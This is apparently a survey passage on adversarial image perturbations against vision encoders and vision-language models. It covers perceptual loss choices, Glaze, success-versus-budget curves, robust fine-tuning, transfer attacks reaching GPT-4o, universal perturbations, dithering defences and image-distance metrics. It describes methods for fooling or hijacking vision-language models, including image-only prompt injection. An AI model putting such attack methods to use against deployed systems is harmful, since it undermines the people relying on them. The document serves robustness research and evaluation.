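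LPIPS, the distance between two images' features in a trained network, does take arrangement into account. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) built attacks around it in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. Their version runs both images through a network, scales the activations at each position to unit length, normalizes for layer size and joins the results into one vector φ. The distance is d = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

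PGD is awkward with this distance, because neither the best step nor the projection has a simple formula. Laidlaw and colleagues approximate both, and also offer an attack that avoids the projection. It maximizes

L(x′) − λ·max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

where L is positive when the classifier is wrong. The second term is a hinge penalty: it costs nothing up to the limit ε and rises in a straight line beyond it. Suppose that in the toy encoder the damage is σδ and the distance is δ itself. Up to ε, every unit of change gains σ. Past ε it gains σ − λ. If λ is larger than σ the attacker stops exactly at ε, and if it is smaller nothing stops the attacker at all. A hinge penalty with enough weight is therefore a bound in another form, and Laidlaw and colleagues adjust λ during the attack to keep the image within the limit. This attack cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%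 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

In some attacks the target network also computes the distance, while in others a separate network does. This matters more for encoders than for classifiers. A classifier can change its label after a small move in its features, but an attack on an encoder aims to move the embedding, so a limit on the same network's features limits success directly. With a separate network, the optimiser looks for changes that move the encoder's features a lot and the other network's only a little. People may still notice those changes. How well LPIPS agrees with people is covered by the evidence on metrics.

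The penalty affects what the perturbation looks like. In *Demiguise Attack*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on classifiers with three penalties, and each version fooled the classifiers on every image. In their examples, the PSNR penalty left obvious noise and the SSIM penalty left noise along the borders, probably because SSIM compares small overlapping windows and a pixel at the edge belongs to fewer of them, so changing it raises the penalty less. The LPIPS penalty gave larger changes that resemble a shift in lighting or contrast. Wang and colleagues call these changes imperceptible, but the comparison rests on a few illustrations, and a viewer who sees the original beside the copy may well notice the change in light.

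Papers also use different versions of LPIPS, so their distances may not be directly comparable. *Demiguise Attack* multiplies the features by weights fitted to human judgements and sums the squared differences, while Laidlaw and colleagues use no fitted weights and take the square root of the sum. Ignoring the weights, a distance of 0.05 in the first version is about 0.22 in the second.

### Texture and frequency

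Other losses steer the change towards places where it is hard to see. Zhao and colleagues tried this with PerC-AL by multiplying each pixel's colour difference by 1 − s, where s is the local texture, measured as the spread of values in a 3 × 3 square around the pixel and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A pixel in gravel with s = 0.9 contributes a tenth of its colour difference to the loss, and one in clear sky with s = 0.02 contributes nearly all of it. In their example image, the change moved from smooth areas to detailed ones. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) also combines colour difference with local texture, but with less computation, by building the perturbation in a colour space where straight-line distance approximates perceived difference.

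Such losses depend on the image having texture to hide the changes, and screenshots and scanned pages have little. The 3 × 3 measure is also crude, because it gives a high score to the outline of a white cup on a black table, where a stray speck beside the edge would be easy to spot.

Frequency losses work on the perturbation as a whole, using a Fourier transform to split it into waves, from low frequencies (slow changes across the picture) to high ones (pixel-level detail). Recent attacks on vision-language models use this split in opposite ways. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) removes the low-frequency centre of the transformed perturbation and penalizes the average size of what remains. The stated reasons are that high-frequency noise can create visible artifacts and can fit details specific to one model's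 preprocessing or patch layer, which makes the attack less effective on other models. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) changes only the middle and high frequencies, because people often miss high-frequency changes.

Both can be right, because visibility depends on how large the image appears, as with the phone and the monitor described earlier. The eye is most sensitive to patterns of roughly 3 to 5 cycles per degree of vision and cannot resolve more than about 50 or 60. The finest pattern a 224-pixel image can hold has 112 cycles. On that phone, held a foot away, the image spans about 2.3 degrees, so the pattern has 48 cycles per degree and is close to invisible. Enlarged to the full height of a 24-inch monitor two feet away, the image spans about 28 degrees, so the same pattern has 4 cycles per degree, where the eye is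 most sensitive. A frequency loss is therefore tied to a viewing distance, even if its designers did not choose one.

### Glaze, where both aims matter to one person

Artists care whether a perturbed picture still looks good, which may matter little to an attacker. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) built *Glaze* for artists who want to post their work online without letting others train an image generator to copy their style. The tool adds a perturbation, called a cloak, that changes how the generator's image encoder represents the style of the work, so a generator trained on the cloaked pictures learns the wrong style.

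Glaze is a targeted attack on an encoder's features. It first picks a target style that is moderately far from the artist's own, from a list of over 1,000. A style-transfer model then redraws the artwork in that style, keeping the subject and layout. Finally, Glaze moves the original's features towards those of the redrawn version by minimizing

‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α·max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0).

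Here Φ is the encoder, Ω(x, T) is the artwork x redrawn in style T, p is the budget and α is the weight. LPIPS(δ) is the distance between the cloaked and original artwork. Because x and Ω(x, T) share their content, the optimiser uses the budget mostly to change style. Shan and colleagues say that earlier cloaking tools shifted all the features at once and failed to stop imitation even with highly visible changes.

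The second term is the same hinge as before, and again the visible change can exceed the budget p if the weight α is too small. Suppose the features start 10 units from the target, each unit of change δ moves them 1 unit closer, and p is 2. At δ = 2 the remaining distance is 8, and further change reduces its square at a rate of 16 per unit. A weight of 16 or more therefore keeps the cloak within the budget, while a weight of 10 lets the change grow to δ = 5, two and a half times the budget. Anyone using such a loss should measure the change in the finished image instead of quoting p.

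Shan and colleagues surveyed over 1,100 artists. Artists compared originals with imitations by a generator trained on the cloaked works, and rated how well Glaze had protected the art. The study also measured protection by using CLIP to classify the imitations by genre, and the table gives the share for which the true genre was not among the top three predictions. Each artist judged visibility by looking at three pairs of original and cloaked art and saying whether they would post the cloaked version on their own website.

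| LPIPS budget p | Artists who rated the protection successful | Imitations in the wrong genre | Artists willing to post the cloaked version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no cloak) | 4.6% | 2.4% | – |
| 0.03 | – | – | 94.3% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 96.0% | over 92% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 98.2% | – |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 32.8% |

Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 adds less than 3 points of protection but lowers willingness by about 60 points. A budget of 0.05, which Shan and colleagues used in the rest of their experiments, therefore looks like the right choice. For comparison, the 8-level attacks of Khanmohammadi and colleagues had an average LPIPS of 0.067.

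Artists may be willing to post an image even when they notice the changes to it. Shan and colleagues describe the cloak at a budget of 0.2 as clearly visible, yet nearly a third of artists would have used it. More than 80% said they already post watermarked or low-resolution copies, which spoil a picture more. Shan explained in UChicago CS's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry* that artists accept large perturbations because having their style stolen would be devastating. Photographers with less to fear would presumably set a lower budget.

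In the original tests, protection held up when the imitator used a different encoder (over 90% of ratings were still favourable) and when the imitator compressed the images or added noise (over 85%). But Shan and colleagues warned that a future countermeasure might expose art that artists had already posted. Later tests found that the ordinary processing social media sites apply to uploads can substantially weaken this kind of protection.

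### Perturbations that follow edges

The formulation also affects whether software can detect an attack. The CLIP-based detector of Krakover and colleagues did poorly against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool on all four classifiers tested, with an AUC between 63% and 86%, compared with 83% to nearly 100% for the other five methods. Two simpler detectors based on noise statistics did no better than guessing on Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool.

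Krakover and colleagues attribute the gap to the way these two methods' perturbations follow edges in the image. They ran an edge-detection filter over 200 images and over the perturbations, and the two sets of edges matched more closely for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool than for the other attacks.

Another possible explanation is the size of the change. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool search for the smallest distortion that succeeds, which on an undefended classifier is usually far less than 8 levels per value. The other five attacks could change each value by up to 8 levels. One of them, Square Attack, changes solid squares of colour instead of adding pixel-level noise, and the detector still reached 94% to 98% against it, which supports the size explanation. Scaling the perturbations of all seven attacks to the same squared error before running the detector would separate the two explanations.

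## How success rises with the size of the perturbation

An attack's success rate depends on its perturbation budget. Plotting success against the size of the change gives a trade-off curve, which can distinguish an attack that searches well from one that succeeds only because it was allowed a larger change.

### Two ways to draw the curve

A researcher can run an attack at several budgets and record the success rate at each. Alternatively, the researcher can find the smallest budget dᵢ at which the attack succeeds on each image i, which is what least-distortion attacks such as Carlini–Wagner try to do in their own norm. These distances contain the whole curve, because the success rate at a budget ε is the share of images that need no more than ε:

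success(ε) = (number of images with dᵢ ≤ ε) / (number of images).

The success rate as a function of perturbation size is the cumulative distribution of the distances the attack needs to succeed. For example, if attack A needs 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 12 levels on ten images, its success rate is 30% at 1 level and 60% at 2 levels.

| Budget (levels) | Images that need no more than this | Success rate |
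| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 30% |
| 2 | 6 | 60% |
| 4 | 8 | 80% |
| 8 | 9 | 90% |
| 16 | 10 | 100% |

The list of distances is more detailed than the table, which narrows the ninth image's distance only to between 5 and 8 levels. The median distance is 2 levels, but the mean is 3.5 because one image needs 12.

An average distance can be misleading without a success rate, because images on which the attack fails have no distance to include. If the search stops at 8 levels, the attack fails on the tenth image, and leaving that image out lowers the mean from 3.5 to 2.6, which makes the attack appear to need smaller changes. An attack that succeeded only on the six easiest images would have a mean of 1.5.

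The formula also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget succeeds at every larger one. A poor search can miss successful attacks at larger budgets, so a measured curve is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. At a budget of 128 levels, an attacker can turn any picture into the same flat grey, because no colour value is further than 128 from the middle of the range. If a model attacked at that budget or above still scores well above its accuracy on a blank grey picture, the search is at fault. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) includes budgets of 128 levels and above in its tests of two chatbots on 500 questions about images.

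### The curve for an ordinary encoder

VEAttack, which moves the patch tokens away from their clean values, gives a usable curve of score against perturbation size for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original CLIP encoder. Scores are CIDEr for COCO and Flickr30k, and accuracy for TextVQA.

| Budget (levels) | Steps | Images | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean) | – | All | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1% |
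| 2 | 100 | 500 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 13.8% |
| 4 | 100 | 500 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 10.1% |
| 8 | 50 | All | 5.5 | 4.5 | 9.4% |

On COCO, the first two levels of perturbation remove 104.7 points, the next two remove 3.7 and the next four remove 1.6. The steep part of the curve therefore lies below the smallest budget in the table, so a sweep of this encoder should include a budget of 1 level.

The rows are not strictly comparable. The clean and 8-level scores cover the full datasets, while the others cover 500 random images, and the 8-level run had half as many steps. In a separate test at 8 levels with 100 steps, Mei and colleagues lowered the COCO score to 3.7, so some of the flattening may come from the shorter run.

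Mei and colleagues place the plateau at about 8 levels and suggest that it comes from a gap between the encoder's output and the features that reach the language model. A simpler explanation is that the scores are already near their minimum. CIDEr cannot fall below zero, and question-answering accuracy cannot fall much below what the language model achieves by guessing.

These are average scores rather than success rates, so the curve is not a cumulative distribution. A researcher could make it one only by choosing a score below which a caption counts as wrong, and the resulting curve would depend on that threshold.

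Success also depends on the attack's goal. Mei and colleagues attacked a smaller CLIP model used as a classifier on 12 datasets, where its average accuracy was 58.8% on clean images. VEAttack reduced this to 7.3% at 4 levels and 4.1% at 8. An attack that used the class names reduced it to 1.3% at 4 levels, so VEAttack, which does not use them, was weaker even with twice the budget. Replacing one object with another takes a larger perturbation than spoiling a caption. In the attacks on Qwen3-VL described earlier, the rate of complete replacement was still rising steeply at 8 levels.

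How much the number of steps changes the curve depends on the model. VEAttack does most of its damage within 10 steps. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that increasing PGD from 10 to 200 steps on ImageNet classifiers lowered the measured robustness of a small DINO model by 2.8 points and that of Swin-B, another transformer, by 35.3 points. A 10-step test would therefore greatly overstate Swin-B's robustness.

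Most published sweeps use the original CLIP, and comparable ones for SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 are hard to find. The closest results are for their predecessors, at a single budget. Belousov and colleagues attacked the original SigLIP inside PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model, with a budget of 3 levels. PaliGemma's accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 77.1% to 51.8% under PGD and to 32.7% under SIA, a stronger attack that averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image. DINOv2 did worse. At the same budget, PGD reduced the smallest model's classification accuracy from 94.9% to zero, and all three sizes tested scored below 1.6% on image retrieval under every attack. Using a larger model of the same design evidently gives no protection by itself, but results at one budget don't reveal how small a perturbation is enough to make accuracy fall sharply.

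### Encoders trained on attacked images

The main way to move the curve is adversarial fine-tuning, which continues an encoder's training on attacked images. In each training step, PGD first finds a small perturbation that does as much harm as possible with the current weights, and an ordinary update then changes the weights to reduce that harm.

TeCoA uses labels to train the encoder to match an attacked photo to the text for its correct class. FARE needs no labels, because it trains the encoder to give an attacked photo the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean one. FARE therefore stays closer to the original encoder, which matters when a developer wants to swap the new encoder into a chatbot built around CLIP.

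Mei and colleagues tested both in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using versions trained with a budget of 4 levels. They attacked each encoder with a budget of 8 levels, then tested each set of attacked images on all three encoders. The table gives COCO captioning scores.

| Attack computed on | LLaVA with plain CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
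| Plain CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

When the attacker uses the system's own encoder, plain CLIP keeps 3% of its clean score, TeCoA 29% and FARE 47%. Robust training preserves much more of the score, even when the perturbation limit is twice the one used in training, but FARE still loses more than half.

On clean images, FARE's captions score 13.1 points below plain CLIP's, and TeCoA's score 27.2 points below. If an attacker has altered a share p of the incoming images at 8 levels, plain CLIP averages 115.5(1 − p) + 3.7p and FARE averages 102.4(1 − p) + 48.6p. FARE scores higher than plain CLIP once p exceeds about 23%, and TeCoA does once p exceeds about 56%. Few services face attacks at anything like that rate, so the case for a robust encoder depends on some errors being far more harmful than a slightly worse caption.

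In the table, TeCoA scores higher on images attacked through plain CLIP (92.2) than on clean images (88.3), probably because the clean score covers the whole dataset and the attacked score covers only a sample of it. Gaps of about 4 points between these rows mean little.

Newer training methods have brought only modest gains so far. At 8 levels, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports average captioning scores 1.8 points above FARE and 8.0 above TeCoA, while plain CLIP fails almost completely. Training with a larger budget doesn't solve the problem either. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026), TeCoA's accuracy under attack kept falling as the attack and training budgets rose together.

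The table also shows that images attacked through plain CLIP hardly affect the robust encoders, while images attacked through TeCoA or FARE badly degrade plain CLIP. Mei and colleagues' explanation is that FARE resists small, fine-grained noise, so the optimiser has to make deeper changes to the features, which also disrupt other encoders. This fits Yang and Zhou's finding that attacks on robust encoders leave more evidence of the target for an independent model to recognise. Publishing a robust encoder therefore protects the systems that adopt it, but also gives attackers a better tool against systems that don't.

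### Reaching models the attacker does not have

A budget of 2 levels is plenty when the attacker has the system's own encoder. Attacks on unseen models usually need 8 to 16 levels, and may fail even then. In the *Proxy Robustness* experiments, CLIP models kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy on images attacked through a different CLIP model at 4 and 8 levels.

Mei and colleagues used 16-level perturbations against chatbots with other encoders. Images attacked through plain CLIP lowered the COCO score of Qwen-VL only from 138.5 to 131.2, while those attacked through FARE lowered it to 101.4. MiniGPT-4 was much less robust, and its score fell from 96.7 to 55.2 with plain CLIP as the source and to 8.9 with FARE.

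Perturbations made on larger encoders transferred poorly to other models, even with a large budget. When Mei and colleagues attacked the encoder of mPLUG-Owl2 at 16 levels, that model's score fell to 9.1, but Qwen-VL still scored 131.8 and LLaVA 114.5 on the same images, barely below their clean scores.

The choice of source encoder can matter as much as the budget. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that concentrates its changes on the parts of a picture mentioned in a caption. The attack counts as successful when a separate model judges that the new caption no longer describes the clean picture. At an average budget of 8 levels, the success rate against LLaVA depended heavily on which source encoder they attacked.

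| Encoder attacked | Success against LLaVA |
| --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (the design LLaVA uses) | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 34.2% |
| DINOv2 | 19.6% |

With the matching encoder, success rose to 66% at 16 levels. Older attacks in the same comparison mostly levelled off between 40% and 50%.

Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 16.6% of images with a budget of 8 levels, and doubling the budget to 16 raised this only to about 20%. Zhang, Bai and colleagues then kept the budget at 8, attacked three CLIP models at once and varied the input randomly during the search. These changes raised success to 80.0% against GPT-4o, and the same method reached 81.7% against GPT-5.4. An attack that levels off with a single source encoder may therefore be limited by a lack of useful search directions rather than by the size of its budget.

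### One perturbation for many images

All the attacks described so far compute a separate perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to any picture, so after the initial calculation each new attack takes almost no computation. It can't exploit the weaknesses of a particular photo, and it has to overcome whatever the photo contains, so it normally needs a larger perturbation budget.

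Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, built such patterns with only a public CLIP model, a list of class names and an unrelated set of photos. Their method, UnivIntruder, calculates how the pattern moves the CLIP embedding of each photo in a batch, and adjusts the pattern until that movement points from the text embedding of the photo's own class towards that of the target class. Using the direction of movement instead of the final embedding keeps quirks of the training photos from shaping the pattern. Random rotation, scaling, shifting, flipping and masking during the 5,000-step search make the pattern less dependent on exact pixel positions.

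They then added the pattern to photos from CIFAR-10 and counted how often unseen classifiers chose the target class.

| Budget (levels) | Success on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- |
| 16 | 71.1% |
| 24 | 92.9% |
| 32 | 96.3% |

UnivIntruder's success curve flattens near 24 levels, whereas VEAttack's is already nearly flat at 4. The comparison overstates how much larger a perturbation must be to work on every image, because UnivIntruder also has to reach a chosen class on models the attacker has never seen. Even so, the perturbation budgets are large. Changing every pixel value by 32 levels gives a PSNR of about 18 dB.

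On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes to CIFAR-10's ten, success at 32 levels averaged 67.1%, although the target was among the classifier's top five guesses 95.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues also tested three existing targeted attacks with the same CLIP model as their only source. The best averaged 28.2%, against 69.7% for UnivIntruder in that comparison. They also ran a small visibility study at several budgets, which belongs with the other evidence on human observers.

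### Dithering as a defence

A defence can also move the curve without changing the encoder. Belousov and colleagues apply Floyd–Steinberg dithering to each image before encoding it. Dithering rounds each colour value to one of a few allowed levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. With three levels (0, 128 and 255), a value of 100 becomes 128, which is 28 too bright, so the algorithm darkens the unprocessed neighbours by a total of 28. This changes fine detail but roughly preserves the average brightness of an area. A blur then smooths out the speckle.

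They tested the defence on the smallest DINOv2 model with attacks at three levels. The table gives classification accuracy under SIA, the strongest attack. An informed attacker is one who includes rounding in the search.

| Defence | Clean images | Ordinary attacker | Informed attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.9% | 0.4% | – |
| Blur | 90.8% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Three levels, dithered | 91.7% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
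| Three levels, dithered, then blur | 90.8% | 79.6% | 77.3% |

Dithering with blur recovers most of the lost accuracy but lowers accuracy on clean images by about 4 points. Blur alone recovers much of the loss, and dithering adds about 10 points. The error-spreading step also matters, because plain rounding to three levels scored only 65.7% under the ordinary attack and 85.9% on clean images.

Dithering with fewer levels removes more of the perturbation but lowers accuracy on clean images. With two levels and no blur, clean accuracy falls to 27.5%, while 20 levels leave the perturbation almost unchanged. Dithering harms larger models less. On image retrieval, the largest of the three DINOv2 models scored 88.9 both on clean images without the defence and on attacked images after three-level dithering.

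The informed attacker is probably weaker than a real one would be. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack includes dithering in the forward pass and ignores it in the backward pass. When Belousov and colleagues applied this at every step, the attack was so weak that even the undefended model scored 91.6%. Their reported worst case comes from settings that applied it only half of the time. The simulated defence also leaves out the blur, which an attacker could easily include. Because dithering preserves local averages, an attacker might also switch to broad, smooth changes that survive it, though Belousov and colleagues did not test this.

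All of these results are for 3 levels, so they cannot show whether the defence would fail at 4 levels or still work at 8.

### Comparing two attacks

Two attacks can be compared fairly at the same perturbation size, by which succeeds more often, or at the same success rate, by which needs the smaller perturbation. If neither is matched, the weaker attack can rank higher.

Suppose attack B needs 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8, 13 and 14 levels on the ten images from the earlier example. A is ahead at every budget below 14 levels, by 60% to 20% at 2 levels and by 90% to 80% at 8. A also reaches 80% success at 4 levels, while B needs 8. But a table that listed B at 8 levels beside A at 2 would make B look better, by 80% to 60%.

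A comparison at different perturbation sizes can still show which attack is better if the one that makes the smaller change does more damage. In the PA-Attack paper, Mei and colleagues compare M-Attack at 16 levels with encoder attacks at 2, and the encoder attacks do more damage. They are therefore better against the chatbots tested, but this is weak evidence about M-Attack's intended use, attacking models whose encoders the attacker does not have.

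The curves for two attacks can also cross, in which case comparing them at one matched budget is not enough. Mei and colleagues used two older encoder attacks, VT-Attack and AttackVLM-ii, as baselines for both of their own methods. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO score after each attack, so a lower score means more damage.

| Attack | Steps | 2 levels | 4 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttackVLM-ii | 100 | 40.9 | 25.8 |
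| VT-Attack | 1,000 | 50.8 | 12.2 |
| VT-Attack | 150 | 66.8 | 29.5 |

With 1,000 steps, VT-Attack is weaker than the other attack at 2 levels but stronger at 4. Linear interpolation puts the crossover just below 3 levels. With 150 steps, VT-Attack is weaker at both sizes. A fair comparison of the two attacks therefore needs to test at least two perturbation sizes and state the amount of computation used.

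Comparing attacks at the same perturbation budget is useless when they all succeed on nearly every image. In a retrieval test on CLIP, three attacks pushed the correct caption out of first place for 99.9% to 100% of images. Any real difference between them would show only at a smaller budget.

Attacks with the same stated budget may not allow the same change per pixel. *Grounding-Driven Attack* lists a budget of 8 levels, as its rivals do, but its 8 is an average over the picture. In the default setting, every pixel may change by 1.6 levels, and the attack divides the rest of the allowance according to how relevant each pixel is to the caption. A pixel with three times the average relevance may change by 1.6 + 3 × 6.4 = 20.8 levels. In a test on Qwen2.5-VL, this setting had a success rate of 37.8%, against 31.4% for VT-Attack. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues capped every pixel at 8 levels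 instead, their method's success rate was 31.2%, about the same as VT-Attack's.

Although the method has a looser limit on its largest change than VT-Attack, its attacked pictures are closer to the originals on two other measures. Their average SSIM is 0.916, compared with 0.898 for VT-Attack, and their LPIPS distance is slightly lower. The result of a matched comparison therefore depends on which distance the researcher matches.

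## What image-distance metrics can and cannot show

Many attack papers report SSIM and LPIPS alongside the perturbation budget, usually as evidence that the change is hard to see. Both metrics measure how much two image files differ. Researchers can use them to rank attacks or to compare an attack with ordinary image processing, but neither has a known threshold at which people stop noticing a change.

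### SSIM, worked by hand

SSIM slides a small window, often 7 × 7 pixels, across both images and computes a score at each position. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average pixel values inside the window in the clean and attacked images, σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations, and σ₁₂ the covariance, which is large when both patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The score is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) × (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂) × (σ₁₂ + C₃)/(σ₁σ₂ + C₃).

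The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure. The constants keep the fractions stable when a patch is nearly uniform. Their usual values are C₁ = (0.01R)², C₂ = (0.03R)² and C₃ = C₂/2, where R is the data range, the gap between the lowest and highest possible pixel values. With that C₃, the product of the contrast and structure factors simplifies to (2σ₁₂ + C₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂). The SSIM of a picture is the average of the SSIM values at all window positions.

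Suppose an attack adds noise of 8/255 to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Then R = 1, C₂ = 0.0009, and the noise variance is (8/255)² ≈ 0.00098. If the noise doesn't change the average brightness, the brightness factor is 1.

- On a flat patch, σ₁ and σ₁₂ are zero, and the score is 0.0009/(0.00098 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.48.
- On a textured patch with a standard deviation of 0.2, σ₁² and σ₁₂ are both 0.04, and the score is 0.0809/0.0819 ≈ 0.99.

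PSNR is 30.1 dB in both cases. Unlike pixel norms, SSIM makes some allowance for the way texture hides noise, but its average over a whole picture depends heavily on how much of the picture is flat. With the same noise, a photo that is half sky and half gravel would have an average SSIM of about 0.73.

The score also depends on the data range R, which the software may get wrong. If the pixels run from 0 to 1 but the program uses a range of −1 to 1, then R = 2, C₂ is four times too large, and the flat patch scores 0.79 instead of 0.48. If the program uses 0 to 255, C₂ is 58.5 and the flat patch scores 0.99998. The textured patch's score hardly changes with R = 2, so the mistake mostly hides damage in smooth areas, where noise is easiest to see. If an 8-level attack uses most of its budget and the average SSIM is still above 0.99, the data range is worth checking.

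SSIM can also stay high when an attack adds an edge, because it barely penalises small shifts in average brightness. Suppose an attacker raises the left half of the plain grey wall by 8 levels and lowers the right half by 8. Windows within each half stay flat and only their average changes, which lowers their SSIM by about 0.002. Only the windows that straddle the seam lose much. On a 224 × 224 picture, the average SSIM is about 0.99, although the wall now has a straight edge of 16 levels down the middle. Random grain of the same size gives an SSIM of 0.48.

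### LPIPS

LPIPS compares the activations of two images in several layers of a network trained to classify photos, commonly AlexNet. Let a and a′ be the lists of activations at one position for the clean and attacked images, each scaled to length 1. The distance, as *R-LPIPS* gives it, is

d = Σⱼ 1/(HⱼWⱼ) · Σ ‖wⱼ ⊙ (aⱼ − a′ⱼ)‖²,

where the inner sum covers all the positions in layer j, Hⱼ and Wⱼ are the layer's height and width, and wⱼ holds one weight per channel. The symbol ⊙ means that each channel's difference is multiplied by its own weight. If a position has two channels with activations (3, 4) in the clean image and (4, 3) in the attacked one, the scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and with weights of 1 the squared difference is 0.08. LPIPS averages such values over each layer and adds up the layers.

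The LPIPS weights come from human judgements in a dataset called BAPPS. People saw a small reference patch and two distorted versions, and chose the one closer to the reference. LPIPS therefore learned to rank distortions, many of them plainly visible, but not to identify the point at which a change becomes noticeable.

LPIPS matches human judgments of image distortion more often than older measures do. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* selected the 12,227 BAPPS examples on which all five people had agreed. LPIPS with AlexNet features matched their choice in 92.4% of cases, SSIM in 80.8% and squared error in 79.7%.

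### Published values and benign references

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images and measured the distance between each attacked image and its clean version at three budgets. The table lists their averages and standard deviations next to the calculated SSIM of the flat and textured patches when every value moves by the full budget.

| Budget (levels) | SSIM, flat patch | SSIM, textured patch | SSIM, RAID images | LPIPS, RAID images |
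| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.09 ± 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 0.24 ± 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.47 ± 0.13 | 0.40 ± 0.16 |

Both metrics change steadily in the expected direction as the budget grows, so they are at least useful for telling budgets apart. But at a budget of 8 levels, the standard deviation of LPIPS is nearly as large as its average, so the same attack with the same limit hardly changes the features of some images and changes those of others a lot.

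Khanmohammadi and colleagues report an average LPIPS of 0.067 and SSIM of 0.892 for their 8-level attack on vision-language models. Their attacked images are slightly closer to the originals than the RAID images are, but the attacks and photos differ, so the gap does not mean much. Their averages also hide some bad cases. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, average LPIPS ranged only from 0.051 to 0.080, but the worst image reached 0.385, about the RAID average at 32 levels. They say the change is perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images.

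A distance of 0.067 can't be judged large or small on its own, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the same metrics to measure the change from two harmless operations. They saved the image as a JPEG at quality 95, which is nearly lossless, and separately cropped it by two pixels and resized it.

| Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack, 8 levels | 0.067 | 0.892 |
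| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

Measured by LPIPS, the attack changes an image about as much as the crop does, and eleven times as much as the JPEG. Measured by SSIM, the attack changes it much less than the crop does (0.892 for the attack and 0.696 for the crop, where higher means more similar). That gap is mainly due to SSIM overstating the damage from the crop. SSIM compares pixels at matching positions, and a crop moves every edge slightly, so fine detail no longer lines up, although a viewer would probably not notice.

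A benign reference of this kind is more informative than a fixed threshold such as "LPIPS below 0.1". LPIPS values depend on the network, the weights, the image size and the version of the formula, so a threshold from another paper may not apply. For example, the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use gives much larger values for small changes. Computing the reference with the same code on the same photos keeps all of these settings the same as in the attack's measurements.

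The choice of reference still matters, because a crop that changes pixels along edges can have the same LPIPS distance as an attack, which may add noise to a clear sky. Random noise with the same perturbation budget would be a useful third reference, because it resembles an attack's perturbation more closely than cropping does. Even with these references, measuring how often people detect a change requires human observers.

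### Two studies that seem to disagree

Sen and colleagues compared metrics with human judgements of attacked images and concluded that the metrics they tested match perception poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared metrics with human judgements, and concluded that LPIPS matches perception well.

If a distance metric matched human perception, all images that people can only just tell from the original would lie at the same distance from it. Sen and colleagues tested this with three photos (a panda, a macaw and a cat) and ten patterns of change for each. Eight patterns were designed by hand and ranged from changing a single red value to changing the whole picture. The other two came from FGSM and PGD attacks on Inception V3, an image classifier. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the pattern gradually and submitted the image when they first noticed a difference. Four trials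 with a sudden, obvious change served as attention checks, and 42 of the 68 participants passed all four.

The published version, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), summarises the mismatch between image distance and human perception as a ratio. Each of ten patterns has a median distance at which people noticed it, and the ratio is the largest of these medians divided by the smallest. A perfect metric would give 1.

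| Distance | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L∞ norm | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Inception V3 features (L2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

The enormous ratios for SSIM have a simple cause. On a 299 × 299 picture, a single changed pixel touches only 49 of about 86,000 window positions, so it barely affects the average however bright the dot is. These ratios depend heavily on the one-value patterns, which about half of the participants never noticed even at 128 levels. (Those attempts do not count towards the medians in the table.)

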